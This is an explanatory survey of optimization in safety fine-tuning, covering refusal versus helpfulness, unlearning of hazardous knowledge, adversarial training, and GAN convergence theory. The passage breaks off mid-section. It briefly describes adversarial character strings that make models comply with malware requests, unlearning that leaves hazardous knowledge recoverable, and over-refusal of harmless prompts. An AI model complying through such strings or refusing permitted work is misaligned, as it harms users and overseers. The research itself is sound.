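# Training a language model on opposing objectives: optimization dynamics in safety fine-tuning

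## The opposing losses and the ways to train on them

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a trained language model to change how it handles dangerous requests or dangerous knowledge. It usually has two aims, such as refusing to help build a weapon while still answering a chemistry student, or removing certain facts while keeping the rest. Developers express each aim as a loss, a number that training reduces. Two losses are opposing objectives when a training step that lowers one often raises the other. How training proceeds depends on the losses themselves, whether the run adds them together or alternates between them, whether they share an optimizer, and how fast each one changes the model.

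### Three pairs of objectives

Refusal and helpfulness are the most familiar opposing pair. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with killing someone may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Researchers call this over-refusal, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes it as a secondary failure that stronger safety training can introduce. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on both objectives with just 500 prompts: 200 harmful ones to refuse, 200 plainly harmless ones to answer, and 100 that sound risky but deserve an answer.

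Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture raised the share of risky-sounding prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered in one benchmark from 26% to 66%, and lowered its score on a collection of safety tests from 0.998 to 0.979. For the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the share rose from 20% to 59% with no change in the safety score, so the two aims do not always trade off, even under the same recipe.

The second pair is forgetting and retaining. Unlearning means training a finished model to behave as if it had never learned chosen data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 200 invented authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model first learns all 4,000 pairs, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest. The retain loss L_r is the ordinary training loss on the authors to keep. The simplest forget loss L_f is the same loss on the authors to forget, with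 its sign flipped so that lowering it makes the correct answers less likely.

A flipped loss has no lower bound, and training on it for too long causes collapse, a sudden drop in general ability. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) therefore stopped such runs after 1 to 2.5 passes through the data instead of the full ten.

Safety researchers apply the same idea to hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also introduces an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) in a chosen direction on hazardous text and keeps the model near its original state on benign text. Ideally, unlearning would produce a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar,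 Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and found no family of methods that achieves this.

The third pair sets resistance to attack against normal behavior on clean (untampered) inputs. For example, an automated search might find a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added to a request for malware. Adversarial training runs such a search during training. One loss rewards refusing the malware request with the string attached, and another rewards a good answer to an ordinary request, such as one for code that sorts a list. In latent adversarial training, the search alters the model's activations instead of the text.

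Whether a model seems normal on clean inputs depends on which inputs one tries. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, examined two unlearned versions of the model Zephyr-7B, one with latent adversarial training added. Both had reportedly kept nearly all of their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But replacing one wrong answer option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data, made performance on the same questions drop sharply.

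### Gradients and optimizers

A model's behavior depends on its weights, a list θ of up to billions of numbers. For a set of N prompts x_i with wanted answers y_i, the usual loss is

```
L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)
```

where p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. The gradient g of the loss holds one number per weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, and the learning rate η sets how far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates g from a small random batch of examples at each step. Momentum replaces g with a running average of recent gradients, so that steady directions build up and noise partly cancels. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey*, give both rules:

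```
SGD:       θ ← θ − η g

Momentum:  m ← β m + (1 − β) g
           θ ← θ − η m
```

Here β, commonly 0.9 or 0.99, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides by its root:

```
Adam:      m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
           v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
           m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ),   v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
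           θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

All operations apply to each weight separately, and t is the step number. The averages m and v, which make up the optimizer state, start at zero, and m̂ and v̂ correct for this. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW, a variant common in language-model work, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

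Adam divides m̂ by √v̂, so it discards the overall scale of the gradients. If both losses are multiplied by ten, every gradient grows tenfold, m̂ and √v̂ grow tenfold too, and the step stays the same, apart from the effect of ε.

### Gradient conflict and the Pareto frontier

Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget and retain losses. A small, plain gradient descent step on the forget loss alone, with learning rate η, changes the retain loss by about −η (g_f · g_r), where g_f · g_r is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradients conflict when this inner product is negative, in which case the step raises the retain loss. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses an equivalent definition, that the cosine of the angle between the gradients is negative.

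Conflicting gradients don't always do harm, as Yu and colleagues point out. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_f = (3, 1) and g_r = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict. Their sum is (2, 3), which has a positive inner product with each of them, so a small step against the sum lowers both losses. If the forget gradient were ten times longer, the sum would be (29, 12), its inner product with g_r would be −5, and a small step against the sum would raise the retain loss. Yu and colleagues expect damage when conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, so that the slope changes quickly enough for a step to overshoot.

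The same calculation applies to over-refusal. For a harmless but risky-sounding prompt, Chen and colleagues compute two loss gradients, one with a refusal as the target answer and one with a helpful answer as the target. If the gradient from harmful prompts has a larger inner product with the refusal gradient than with the helpful one, a small training step on harmful prompts also makes refusal relatively more likely on the harmless prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to the refusal gradients than to the helpful ones.

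For most pairs of losses, no setting of the model's weights minimizes both. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard vocabulary. One model dominates another if none of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal. Plotted with one loss on each axis, the Pareto optimal models trace the Pareto frontier, the curve of best achievable trade-offs. (*SIMS* (2026) uses "Pareto set" for the weights and "Pareto front" for the curve.) A training method that forgets more and retains less than another may only have moved along the curve. It is better only if it reaches points that dominate the other method's.

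The simplest way to search for the frontier is to minimize a weighted sum, w_f L_f + w_r L_r, with fixed positive weights. Its exact minimum is always Pareto optimal. If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), varying the weights can reach the whole frontier. In general, as *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes, a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of the frontier and misses stretches that bulge away from the origin. Nobody can compute the true frontier of a language model, so experimenters train many models, drop the dominated ones and plot the rest.

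### Five ways to combine two losses

In the pseudocode below, step(S, g) feeds a gradient g into the running averages in the state S and returns the resulting change, learning rate included. Joint updating uses the gradient of the weighted sum at every step:

```
repeat:
    g = w_f · ∇L_f(θ) + w_r · ∇L_r(θ)
    θ = θ − step(S, g)
```

Most unlearning methods for language models use joint updating, according to *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Mixing two kinds of example in one dataset has the same effect on average, with each kind weighted by its share of the data, so the 500-prompt training set above is also an example of joint updating.

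Alternating updating takes the losses in turn. With shared state, both feed the same running averages:

```
repeat:
    θ = θ − step(S, ∇L_f(θ))
    θ = θ − step(S, ∇L_r(θ))
```

The turns are less separate than they look. With β₁ = 0.9 and strict alternation, the current gradient supplies a tenth of the momentum. Adding up the older terms, about 53% of the weight in a forget step's average falls on forget gradients and 47% on retain gradients. With separate state, each loss has averages of its own:

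```
repeat:
    θ = θ − step(S_f, ∇L_f(θ))
    θ = θ − step(S_r, ∇L_r(θ))
```

Because Adam's updates don't depend on the scale of the loss, multiplying L_f by ten no longer changes anything. The balance between the losses depends on their learning rates and on how many update steps each one gets.

A constraint replaces the fixed weight with a limit. The developer picks a main loss L₀ and a ceiling c for a second loss L₁, and a constraint multiplier λ rises while L₁ is above the ceiling and falls while it is below:

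```
repeat:
    a few times:
        θ = θ − step(S, ∇[L₀(θ) + λ · (L₁(θ) − c)])
    λ = max(0, λ + η_λ · (L₁(θ) − c))
```

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) train for safety this way in *Every Sample Counts*. Their main loss keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Their constraints require the probability of refusal to stay above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every safe one. They keep a multiplier for each training example and add a squared penalty, which the sketch omits. If λ stayed constant, the scheme would reduce to joint updating with a fixed weight.

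The last scheme has two players with their own weights. The model has θ. An attacker, for instance a second network that writes hostile prompts, has φ. A(θ, φ) is the model's loss on the attacker's prompts and L_clean its loss on ordinary ones:

```
repeat:
    φ = φ + step(S_φ, ∇_φ A(θ, φ))
    θ = θ − step(S_θ, ∇_θ [A(θ, φ) + w · L_clean(θ)])
```

The plus sign in the attacker's line means that the attacker is updated to increase the same loss the model is trained to reduce. In many forms of adversarial training, the attacker starts a new search for each batch and keeps nothing from earlier ones. If it has its own weights that carry over between batches, its learning rate can be set separately from the model's. Training with a large gap between the two rates is called two-timescale training.

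### One set of weights, or a second set that moves against it

Joint updating and both forms of alternating updating train the same weights on both losses. Each loss is a fixed function of θ, apart from the randomness of batches, and every step descends the gradient of one loss or of their weighted sum. A developer can compute that sum during training and check whether it falls.

With a constraint or an attacker, training also updates a second set of variables that works against the model. The constraint's multiplier grows while the model violates the limit, and the attacker's weights shift toward whatever the model handles badly. The loss that the model minimizes therefore changes during training, and a rise in it may mean that the attacker has improved. The natural end point is an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own variables, but training can also circle this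 point without converging.

Alternating updating with separate state has two optimizers but only one set of weights, so a theorem about two players, each with its own weights, does not carry over to it without further argument. People mix up the two cases because both can involve two optimizers and two learning rates.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Yu and colleagues prove that gradient projection, which removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The proof assumes a small enough step and convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Kingma and Ba made a similar assumption in their analysis of Adam, said that the analysis did not cover multilayer networks, and tested those experimentally.

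Zhong and colleagues tracked the angle between forget and retain gradients while the small model Phi-1.5 unlearned 20 of the invented authors, and the angle swung widely. This measurement describes a single run, with one model, one task and one optimizer. Determining whether the swings did any damage requires a controlled comparison, in which two runs share the model, the data and the number of steps and differ in a single choice. Developers' reports on large training runs provide evidence at a larger scale, but they seldom include a second run for comparison.

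Even a controlled comparison can mislead if its shared settings suit one method better. Researchers auditing a method check for this by tuning the baseline just as carefully. Xin and colleagues did this for specialized methods of training on several tasks and found no gain over well-chosen fixed weights. They also simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates. Results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of those three rates as with the random seed at the best setting, so error bars from repeated seeds can badly understate the uncertainty.

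Unlearning research is vulnerable to the same problem. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset often fail on another. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. It found that under many untuned configurations, the models forgot the retain data about as fast as the forget data, but the strongest methods did far better once each method's settings were tuned separately.

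## Theory: two losses acting on one set of weights

Plain gradient descent, without momentum or Adam, is simple enough to work through on paper. Suppose the forget and retain losses have separate learning rates, η_f and η_r, and every step uses both gradients:

```
θ ← θ − (η_f g_f + η_r g_r)
```

The expression in parentheses is the gradient of η_f L_f + η_r L_r, so the step descends a sum of the two losses weighted by their learning rates. Under these conditions, giving each loss its own learning rate is equivalent to joint updating.

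### A learning-rate ratio is a loss weight

The ratio of the two rates determines where training ends. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ and the losses L_f = (θ − 1)²/2 and L_r = (θ + 1)²/2, whose minima lie at 1 and −1. With equal rates, training ends at 0. With η_f three times η_r, it ends at 0.5. Dividing both rates by ten slows training but leaves the end point at 0.5.

Raising the retain loss's learning rate repairs more damage per step, but it also changes the compromise that training moves toward, which may be just another point on the same Pareto frontier. The same is approximately true when the losses alternate, where taking two retain steps per forget step acts much like doubling the retain weight. Adam's rescaling breaks the exact equivalence.

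The 2026 paper *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* sets η_f = cη_r, with c below 1, to limit the instability of gradient ascent on the forget data. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to weighting the forget loss by c.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) describes most optimization-based unlearning as minimizing a loss that trades off retention against forgetting, with a single weight, ρ, on the forgetting term. At ρ = 0, the minimum is the model retrained without the forget data, which is the usual ideal. Any larger ρ adds gradient ascent on the forget data, which generally moves the end point away from that ideal. But at ρ = 0 a trained model barely moves, because it already fits the retain data and the gradient is small.

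Joint descent and ascent can end very far from the ideal, a model retrained without the forget examples. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) shows this for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero and the balance between the losses approaches the ratio of forget to retain examples, the distance between the resulting model and the retrained model grows without limit. In the same limit, the original model, with no unlearning, approaches the retrained model.

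### When deviations from the old minimum grow

The one-weight example has an end point because both losses are bowl-shaped. A flipped loss can be an upside-down bowl, and then the weighting also determines whether an end point exists. Chang and Khanna (2026) study this in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* using a linear stability analysis. They approximate the loss near a minimum by a quadratic and check whether small deviations grow or shrink.

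Let w be the deviation of the weights from the minimum that ordinary training reached. H_R and H_F are the Hessians (matrices of second derivatives, which describe curvature) of the ordinary loss on the retain and forget data. Forgetting has weight α and retaining has weight 1 − α. Near the minimum, each gradient is roughly the Hessian times w, so an average step of descent on the retain data and ascent on the forget data multiplies w by a matrix J:

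```
w ← J w,   J = I − η(1−α) H_R + ηα H_F
```

The retain term pulls the model back toward the minimum, and the forget term pushes it away. For a single weight with both curvatures equal to 1, setting α = 0.6 and η = 0.01 gives J = 1 − 0.004 + 0.006 = 1.002. Deviations from the minimum then grow by a factor of 1.002 per step and double in about 350 steps. With α = 0.4, J is 0.998 and deviations shrink.

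In one dimension, deviations grow when α times the forget curvature exceeds (1 − α) times the retain curvature. If the learning rate is too small for steps to overshoot, it affects only how fast deviations grow or shrink. With many weights, the same comparison applies to each direction. Deviations grow most easily in directions where the forget loss curves strongly and the retain loss is nearly flat, and moving in those directions does little harm to performance on the retained data.

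Real training uses random batches, so J varies from step to step. Chang and Khanna therefore track the average squared deviation, which can grow even when the average J would shrink the deviation. The size of this effect depends on coherence, the degree to which the losses of different examples curve in the same directions.

The simulation has 50 retain and 50 forget examples and α = 0.1. Suppose each batch draws about five examples from each set. If every example has curvature 2 along one common direction, the average squared deviation grows only for learning rates above about 1.0. If instead each retain example has curvature 100 along a separate direction, shared with one forget example, the average curvature in each direction is still 2, but growth begins at a learning rate of about 0.10. This happens because a batch seldom contains an example with curvature in a given direction, and when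 it does, the step overshoots.

To define coherence, Chang and Khanna blend the Hessian H_i of each retain example with the Hessian H_j of each forget example. Here n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets, B is the batch size, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix:

```
C_r = η²(1−α)² (1/n_r)(1/B − 1/n_r)
C_f = η² α²    (1/n_f)(1/B − 1/n_f)

D_ij = (√C_r H_i + √C_f H_j) / (√C_r + √C_f)

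S_(ij),(kl) = ‖ D_ij^½ D_kl^½ ‖_F

σ = λ_max(S) / max λ_max(D_ij)
```

Each entry of S measures how well two blended Hessians align (the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries). The coherence σ is large when most of them do. With D as the average of all the D_ij, their theorem guarantees that the average squared deviation grows without limit if

```
λ_max(D) ≥ √2 σ / ( η [ (1−α) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + α n_r √(n_f/B − 1) ] )
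```

Greater coherence raises the threshold, so a model whose examples align is harder to change. In simulations of 1,000 updates, the boundary between growth and shrinkage was close to the predicted one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With full batches, both square roots become zero and the threshold becomes infinite, yet the one-weight example above grows without batch noise. To show that the threshold is tight, Chang and Khanna construct a case that converges just below a similar bound, but the forget examples in that case have no curvature, so it doesn't test how the two losses compete.

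### Escape or collapse

Chang and Khanna count unlearning as a success if the weights leave the old minimum and as a failure otherwise. They defend this criterion by noting that earlier work also measures unlearning by the forget loss or by distance in weight space. But researchers who unlearn language models usually describe runaway movement of the weights as collapse. *Stable Forgetting* (2025), for example, proves that ascent on the usual loss can make weights and gradients grow without bound, and introduces a bounded function of the trainable weights to prevent this.

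The quadratic approximation cannot predict whether a model will settle at useful weights or end up producing gibberish, because a deviation that keeps growing in the approximation grows without limit. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so either outcome is possible.

A model can leave the minimum even without any forget loss. In the example where each retain example has its own direction, the critical learning rate is still about 0.10 when α is set to 0. The growth in that example comes almost entirely from oversized descent steps on the retain data. By the paper's criterion, this would count as success even though nothing in the run targets the forget data.

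Chang and Khanna also tested real images by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with different amounts of added noise. They expected more noise to cause more memorization and easier forgetting. After 450 steps of unlearning with α = 0.3, the average forget loss was 2.5 at the lowest noise level and 5.6 at the highest. This agrees with their prediction, but they recorded only the forget loss in this test, so the networks may have lost other abilities as well.

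The analysis also assumes that the gradient of every example is zero at the minimum. A network that has fitted its training set perfectly comes close to this, and a language model fine-tuned until it recites TOFU's answers about invented authors might too. A model pretrained on a huge body of text does not come close, because it cannot predict most of that text exactly.

### How much weight the retain loss needs

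Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, derive a minimum weight for the retain loss. With a as the retain weight, training minimizes

```
a · (mean loss on retain data) − (1 − a) · (mean loss on forget data)
```

For |R| retain and |F| forget examples, their guarantee requires

```
a ≥ |R| / (|F| + |R|)
```

At exactly this value, every example has the same weight, with a plus sign for retain examples and a minus sign for forget examples. The formula would give 0.9 for forgetting 20 of TOFU's 200 authors and 0.99 for forgetting two. Above the minimum, the training loss converges with high probability, and the error on new data is small if the useful signal in the data is strong enough.

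The proof covers a two-layer image classifier with two classes. One patch of each image carries a signal that depends only on the class, and the other patches are random noise. The proof assumes that the data has far more dimensions than there are training examples, the learning rate and initial weights are small, the labels are correct, and the forget set is less than half of the data. The bound on a is also an assumption, so it is a sufficient condition in this setting, but the proof does not show that smaller values of a must fail.

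On larger networks, the retain weight given by the formula may not even be sufficient. Tang and Khanna lowered the retain weight step by step while unlearning with ResNet-50, a larger image network, on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The formula gives a weight of about 0.93 for this setup, but a combined score for forgetting, retaining and test accuracy began to fall before the weight had dropped to that value. They conclude that the required weight also depends on signal strength. Models trained with ordinary SGD failed soonest. Models trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss in order to find flatter minima, tolerated lower retain weights.

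The stability analysis gives a much lower figure. With equal curvatures and no batch noise, J shrinks deviations whenever the retain weight exceeds 0.5. But J only determines whether the model stays near its old minimum, while Tang and Khanna want a model that still classifies new images correctly. With either figure, the weight still needs to be tuned on the model being trained.

### What taking turns changes

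Now let the losses alternate, with the same learning rate η for both. H_f and H_r are the Hessians of the training losses L_f and L_r, so with a flipped forget loss H_f is −H_F. After a forget step, the model computes the retain gradient at a new point, θ − ηg_f, where that gradient is approximately g_r − ηH_r g_f. Leaving out terms of order η³ and smaller, the possible results are

```
joint:         θ − η(g_f + g_r)
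forget first:  θ − η(g_f + g_r) + η² H_r g_f
retain first:  θ − η(g_f + g_r) + η² H_f g_r

forget first − retain first = η² (H_r g_f − H_f g_r)
```

The expression H_r g_f − H_f g_r is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) proves this expansion for losses that are three times differentiable and whose curvature doesn't change too abruptly. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) explains that if the bracket is zero everywhere, the result of training in infinitely small steps depends only on the total amount of training on each loss, not on the order of the steps.

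When steps are small, the order of updates matters much less than the relative weights of the two losses. In the one-weight example with minima at 1 and −1 and η = 0.01, joint updating ends at 0. Strict alternation ends in a cycle, at about 0.005 after each forget step and −0.005 after each retain step. Tripling the forget learning rate moves the end point to 0.5, a hundred times as far from 0. Order can matter much more when training takes many steps in a row on one loss, because the model moves further before it is updated on the other.

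Alternating ascent and descent may also make training more stable, though it does not help determine where the weights end up. *Ascent Fails to Forget* notes that alternation may prevent some of the divergence that occurs when the two are simultaneous, but that it does not reduce the harm these methods do to the model.

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, compares joint and successive steps by backward error analysis. Gradient descent moves in finite jumps, while gradient flow is the smooth path of steepest descent. The analysis looks for a slightly modified loss whose smooth path passes through the points that the jumps reach. For equal weights, the modified losses are

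```
joint:        L_f + L_r + (η/4)‖g_f‖² + (η/4)‖g_r‖² + (η/2) g_f · g_r

alternating:  L_f + L_r + (η/4)‖g_f‖² + (η/4)‖g_r‖²
              with an extra drift of (η/2)(H_r g_f − H_f g_r)
```

The drift given here is for updates that take the forget step first. The squared-gradient terms favor flat regions, which Dherin considers beneficial. Joint updating also adds a term proportional to the inner product of the two gradients, and lowering it moves the weights toward regions where the gradients conflict more. In alternating updating, the Lie bracket replaces this term. The bracket is usually not the gradient of any loss. For two quadratic losses with the same minimum, for instance, it adds a slight rotation around that minimum.

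This is a possible but weak argument for alternation. The inner-product term is proportional to the learning rate, so it is small when the steps are small, and Dherin ran no experiments to test whether it matters.

A developer can cancel the leading effect of step order by reversing every second pair of steps, as in forget, retain, retain, forget. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) show this in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* for a pass through a sequence of batches followed by a pass in reverse. Averaging over all possible orders has the same result. Their analysis requires the learning rate times the number of steps in a pass to be small, which they call an extreme approximation for normal training.

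### Does the Lie bracket predict damage?

Dherin conjectured that a nonzero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill while a model learns a new one. In unlearning terms, this is damage to the retained data. Kwapong tested the conjecture in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (November 2026).

Kwapong split three image collections (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs) into five two-class tasks each. A small network learned task A and then task B, using plain SGD without momentum. Each setup had 100 runs, with five random seeds for each of the 20 ordered pairs of tasks. Kwapong computed the size of the bracket during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on B, then used rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, to check how well that size ranked the runs by the eventual rise in A's test loss.

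The calculation used only a stored summary of A's gradient and its 20 strongest directions of curvature, without any of A's data. The baseline was the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that multiplies each weight's squared movement by an estimate of its importance to A.

Forgetting was faster when the tasks shared outputs. Average accuracy on A then fell by 19 to 35 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in the well-learned setups where each task had its own outputs.

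| Setup | Bracket, slow | EWC, slow | Bracket, fast | EWC, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a pretrained network | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, small network trained on raw pixels | −0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The bracket was the better predictor of slow forgetting in the three setups where the network had learned A well. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved far from the point the stored summary described. With A's data available, the bracket's correlation rose to 0.69 on MNIST and 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 features.

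The bracket failed on the raw CIFAR-10 images, where the network reached only 78% accuracy on a task trained alone. If δ is the movement of the weights during training on B, the change in A's loss is approximately

```
g_A · δ + ½ δᵀ H_A δ
```

The first part is slope and the second is curvature. In the well-learned setups, A's remaining gradient was only 2% to 7% as large as B's, and curvature caused most of the damage. In the half-learned setup with slow forgetting, A's gradient was 94% as large as B's and slope caused 57% of the damage, which the bracket does not capture.

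The same expansion applies at the start of unlearning. If the model already fits the retain data, g_r is close to zero, so the inner product g_f · g_r is also close to zero and the gradients show little conflict. Moving far along the forget gradient can still increase the retain loss substantially because of that loss's curvature.

Kwapong's networks had fewer than 300,000 weights and learned each task in one long block, so the correlations may not hold for a language model that switches losses at every step. According to *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026), a normalized version of the bracket also becomes unreliable when two gradients nearly cancel, because a high value may reflect the cancellation rather than a large bracket.

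Kwapong used plain SGD because the bracket formula applies to updates without memory. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) finds that with momentum or Adam, update order can have an effect proportional to η instead of η². At a learning rate of 0.01, this could make the effect a hundred times as large.

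## Theory: each player has its own weights and learning rate

Much of the theory for two players with separate weights comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into, for example, pictures of faces, and a discriminator network scores whether a picture looks real or generated. In the basic version, both networks train on the same function f. The discriminator updates its weights to increase f and the generator updates its weights to decrease f, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

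### Rotation

The simplest such game has one weight per player and f(x, y) = xy, where x minimizes and y maximizes. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players move at once, a step with learning rate η is

```
x_new = x − η y
y_new = y + η x
```

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The squares of the two new values sum to (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the point spirals outward and its distance doubles about every 139 steps. With a smaller learning rate, the distance grows more slowly but still increases at every step.

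If the players take turns updating, y's step uses the new x, and the quantity x² − ηxy + y² stays constant. For any η below 2, the point (x, y) therefore moves around an ellipse and neither diverges nor converges.

Giving the players different learning rates doesn't help either. Suppose y learns τ times as fast as x. With infinitely small steps, τx² + y² stays constant, so the point still circles, now along an ellipse and √τ times as fast. If x's learning rate stays the same, the distance grows even faster than before with simultaneous steps of ordinary size.

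Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a tiny GAN with the same behavior. Every real data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a single weight, its slope. While the generator's output is on one side of zero, the slope steepens and pushes the output toward zero. The slope is steepest when the output reaches zero, so the output overshoots to the other side and the cycle repeats. Using different learning rates for the two networks did not help, but adding a penalty on the discriminator's slope made training converge near the equilibrium.

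### Eigenvalues and the largest safe step

For more complicated games, the test is to linearize the updates around an equilibrium. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of the players' directions of movement, (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y), at that point. The real part of each eigenvalue λ of M determines whether small deviations shrink or grow, and the imaginary part determines how fast they rotate. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, show that simultaneous updates converge from nearby starting points if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and the learning rate h satisfies

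```
h < 2 |Re λ| / |λ|²     for every eigenvalue λ
```

With an eigenvalue of −0.1, the condition holds for any learning rate h below 20. The pair −0.1 ± i has the same inward pull but adds rotation, which lowers the limit to about 0.2. In the game xy, the eigenvalues are ±i, so there is no inward pull and no positive learning rate satisfies the condition.

Plain gradient descent on a single loss cannot produce this kind of rotation, and that includes joint updating on a forget loss and a retain loss. In this case M is the negative Hessian, which is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real. In a zero-sum game, the entries of M that couple the two players have opposite signs, which makes complex eigenvalues possible.

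The 2017 paper also measured the eigenvalues of a small GAN trained on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Near the equilibrium, most were very close to the imaginary axis. With simultaneous updates, the generator's output jumped from cluster to cluster without settling.

According to the 2018 paper, realistic data such as photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. The basic loss does not push the discriminator's slope toward zero in directions that leave this surface, so the inward pull is missing there.

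### One fast player and one slow one

If one player is slow enough, the other can nearly finish its own optimization before the first has moved much. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, use this idea to prove convergence. Let w be the discriminator's weights and θ the generator's. At step n their learning rates are b_n and a_n, and each update uses a noisy gradient from a random batch. The theorem has five assumptions:

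- The gradients change smoothly, without jumps (technically, they are Lipschitz). Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink, violate this.
- Each learning rate shrinks toward zero, slowly enough that its sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The generator's rate also shrinks faster, so that a_n / b_n goes to zero.
- The batch noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
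- For any fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a locally stable optimum that changes smoothly with θ. With the discriminator always at that optimum, the generator settles too.
- All weights stay bounded.

Under these assumptions, training converges with probability one to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can lower its own loss by making a small change alone. The second condition requires the ratio a_n / b_n to go to zero, so the rates a_n = 1/n and b_n = n^(−2/3) meet it, but rates with a constant ratio don't. The proof comes from a 1997 result by Borkar. Heusel and colleagues extend it to Adam under further conditions, including that the average squared gradients don't change over time.

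The result depends mostly on the fourth assumption. The game xy violates it, because for any positive x the best y is infinite. The tiny GAN violates it for the same reason. Even when the assumption holds, the result covers only runs that begin close enough to a stable equilibrium.

The experiments used constant learning rates, which the theorem does not cover. Heusel and colleagues measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which they introduced in the same paper. FID compares the mean and covariance of features that an image classifier computes from real and generated images, and a lower score is better. DCGAN and WGAN-GP are GAN designs, and the second column gives the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's.

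| Design and images | Ratio | FID, two rates | FID, one shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.02 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, SVHN house numbers | 0.1 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.1 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave better results than a shared rate in every comparison, even though Heusel and colleagues had tuned the shared rate as well. But in all four DCGAN runs the generator had the higher rate, the reverse of what the theorem would suggest. They reply that a learning rate doesn't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other, so the discriminator may still be the less disturbed network. If so, the theorem gives a developer little guidance on which rate to raise. The WGAN-GP comparison also changed both the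 learning rates and the number of discriminator updates per generator update, which fell from five in the original code to one in the new method.

### When a finite ratio is enough

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove a result for constant ratios. They use two kinds of equilibrium. Write f_xx, f_xy and f_yy for the matrices of second derivatives, where "> 0" means upward curvature in every direction and "< 0" downward. Both slopes are zero at either kind of equilibrium, and in addition

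```
strict local Nash:    f_yy < 0   and   f_xx > 0
strict local minmax:  f_yy < 0   and   f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx > 0
```

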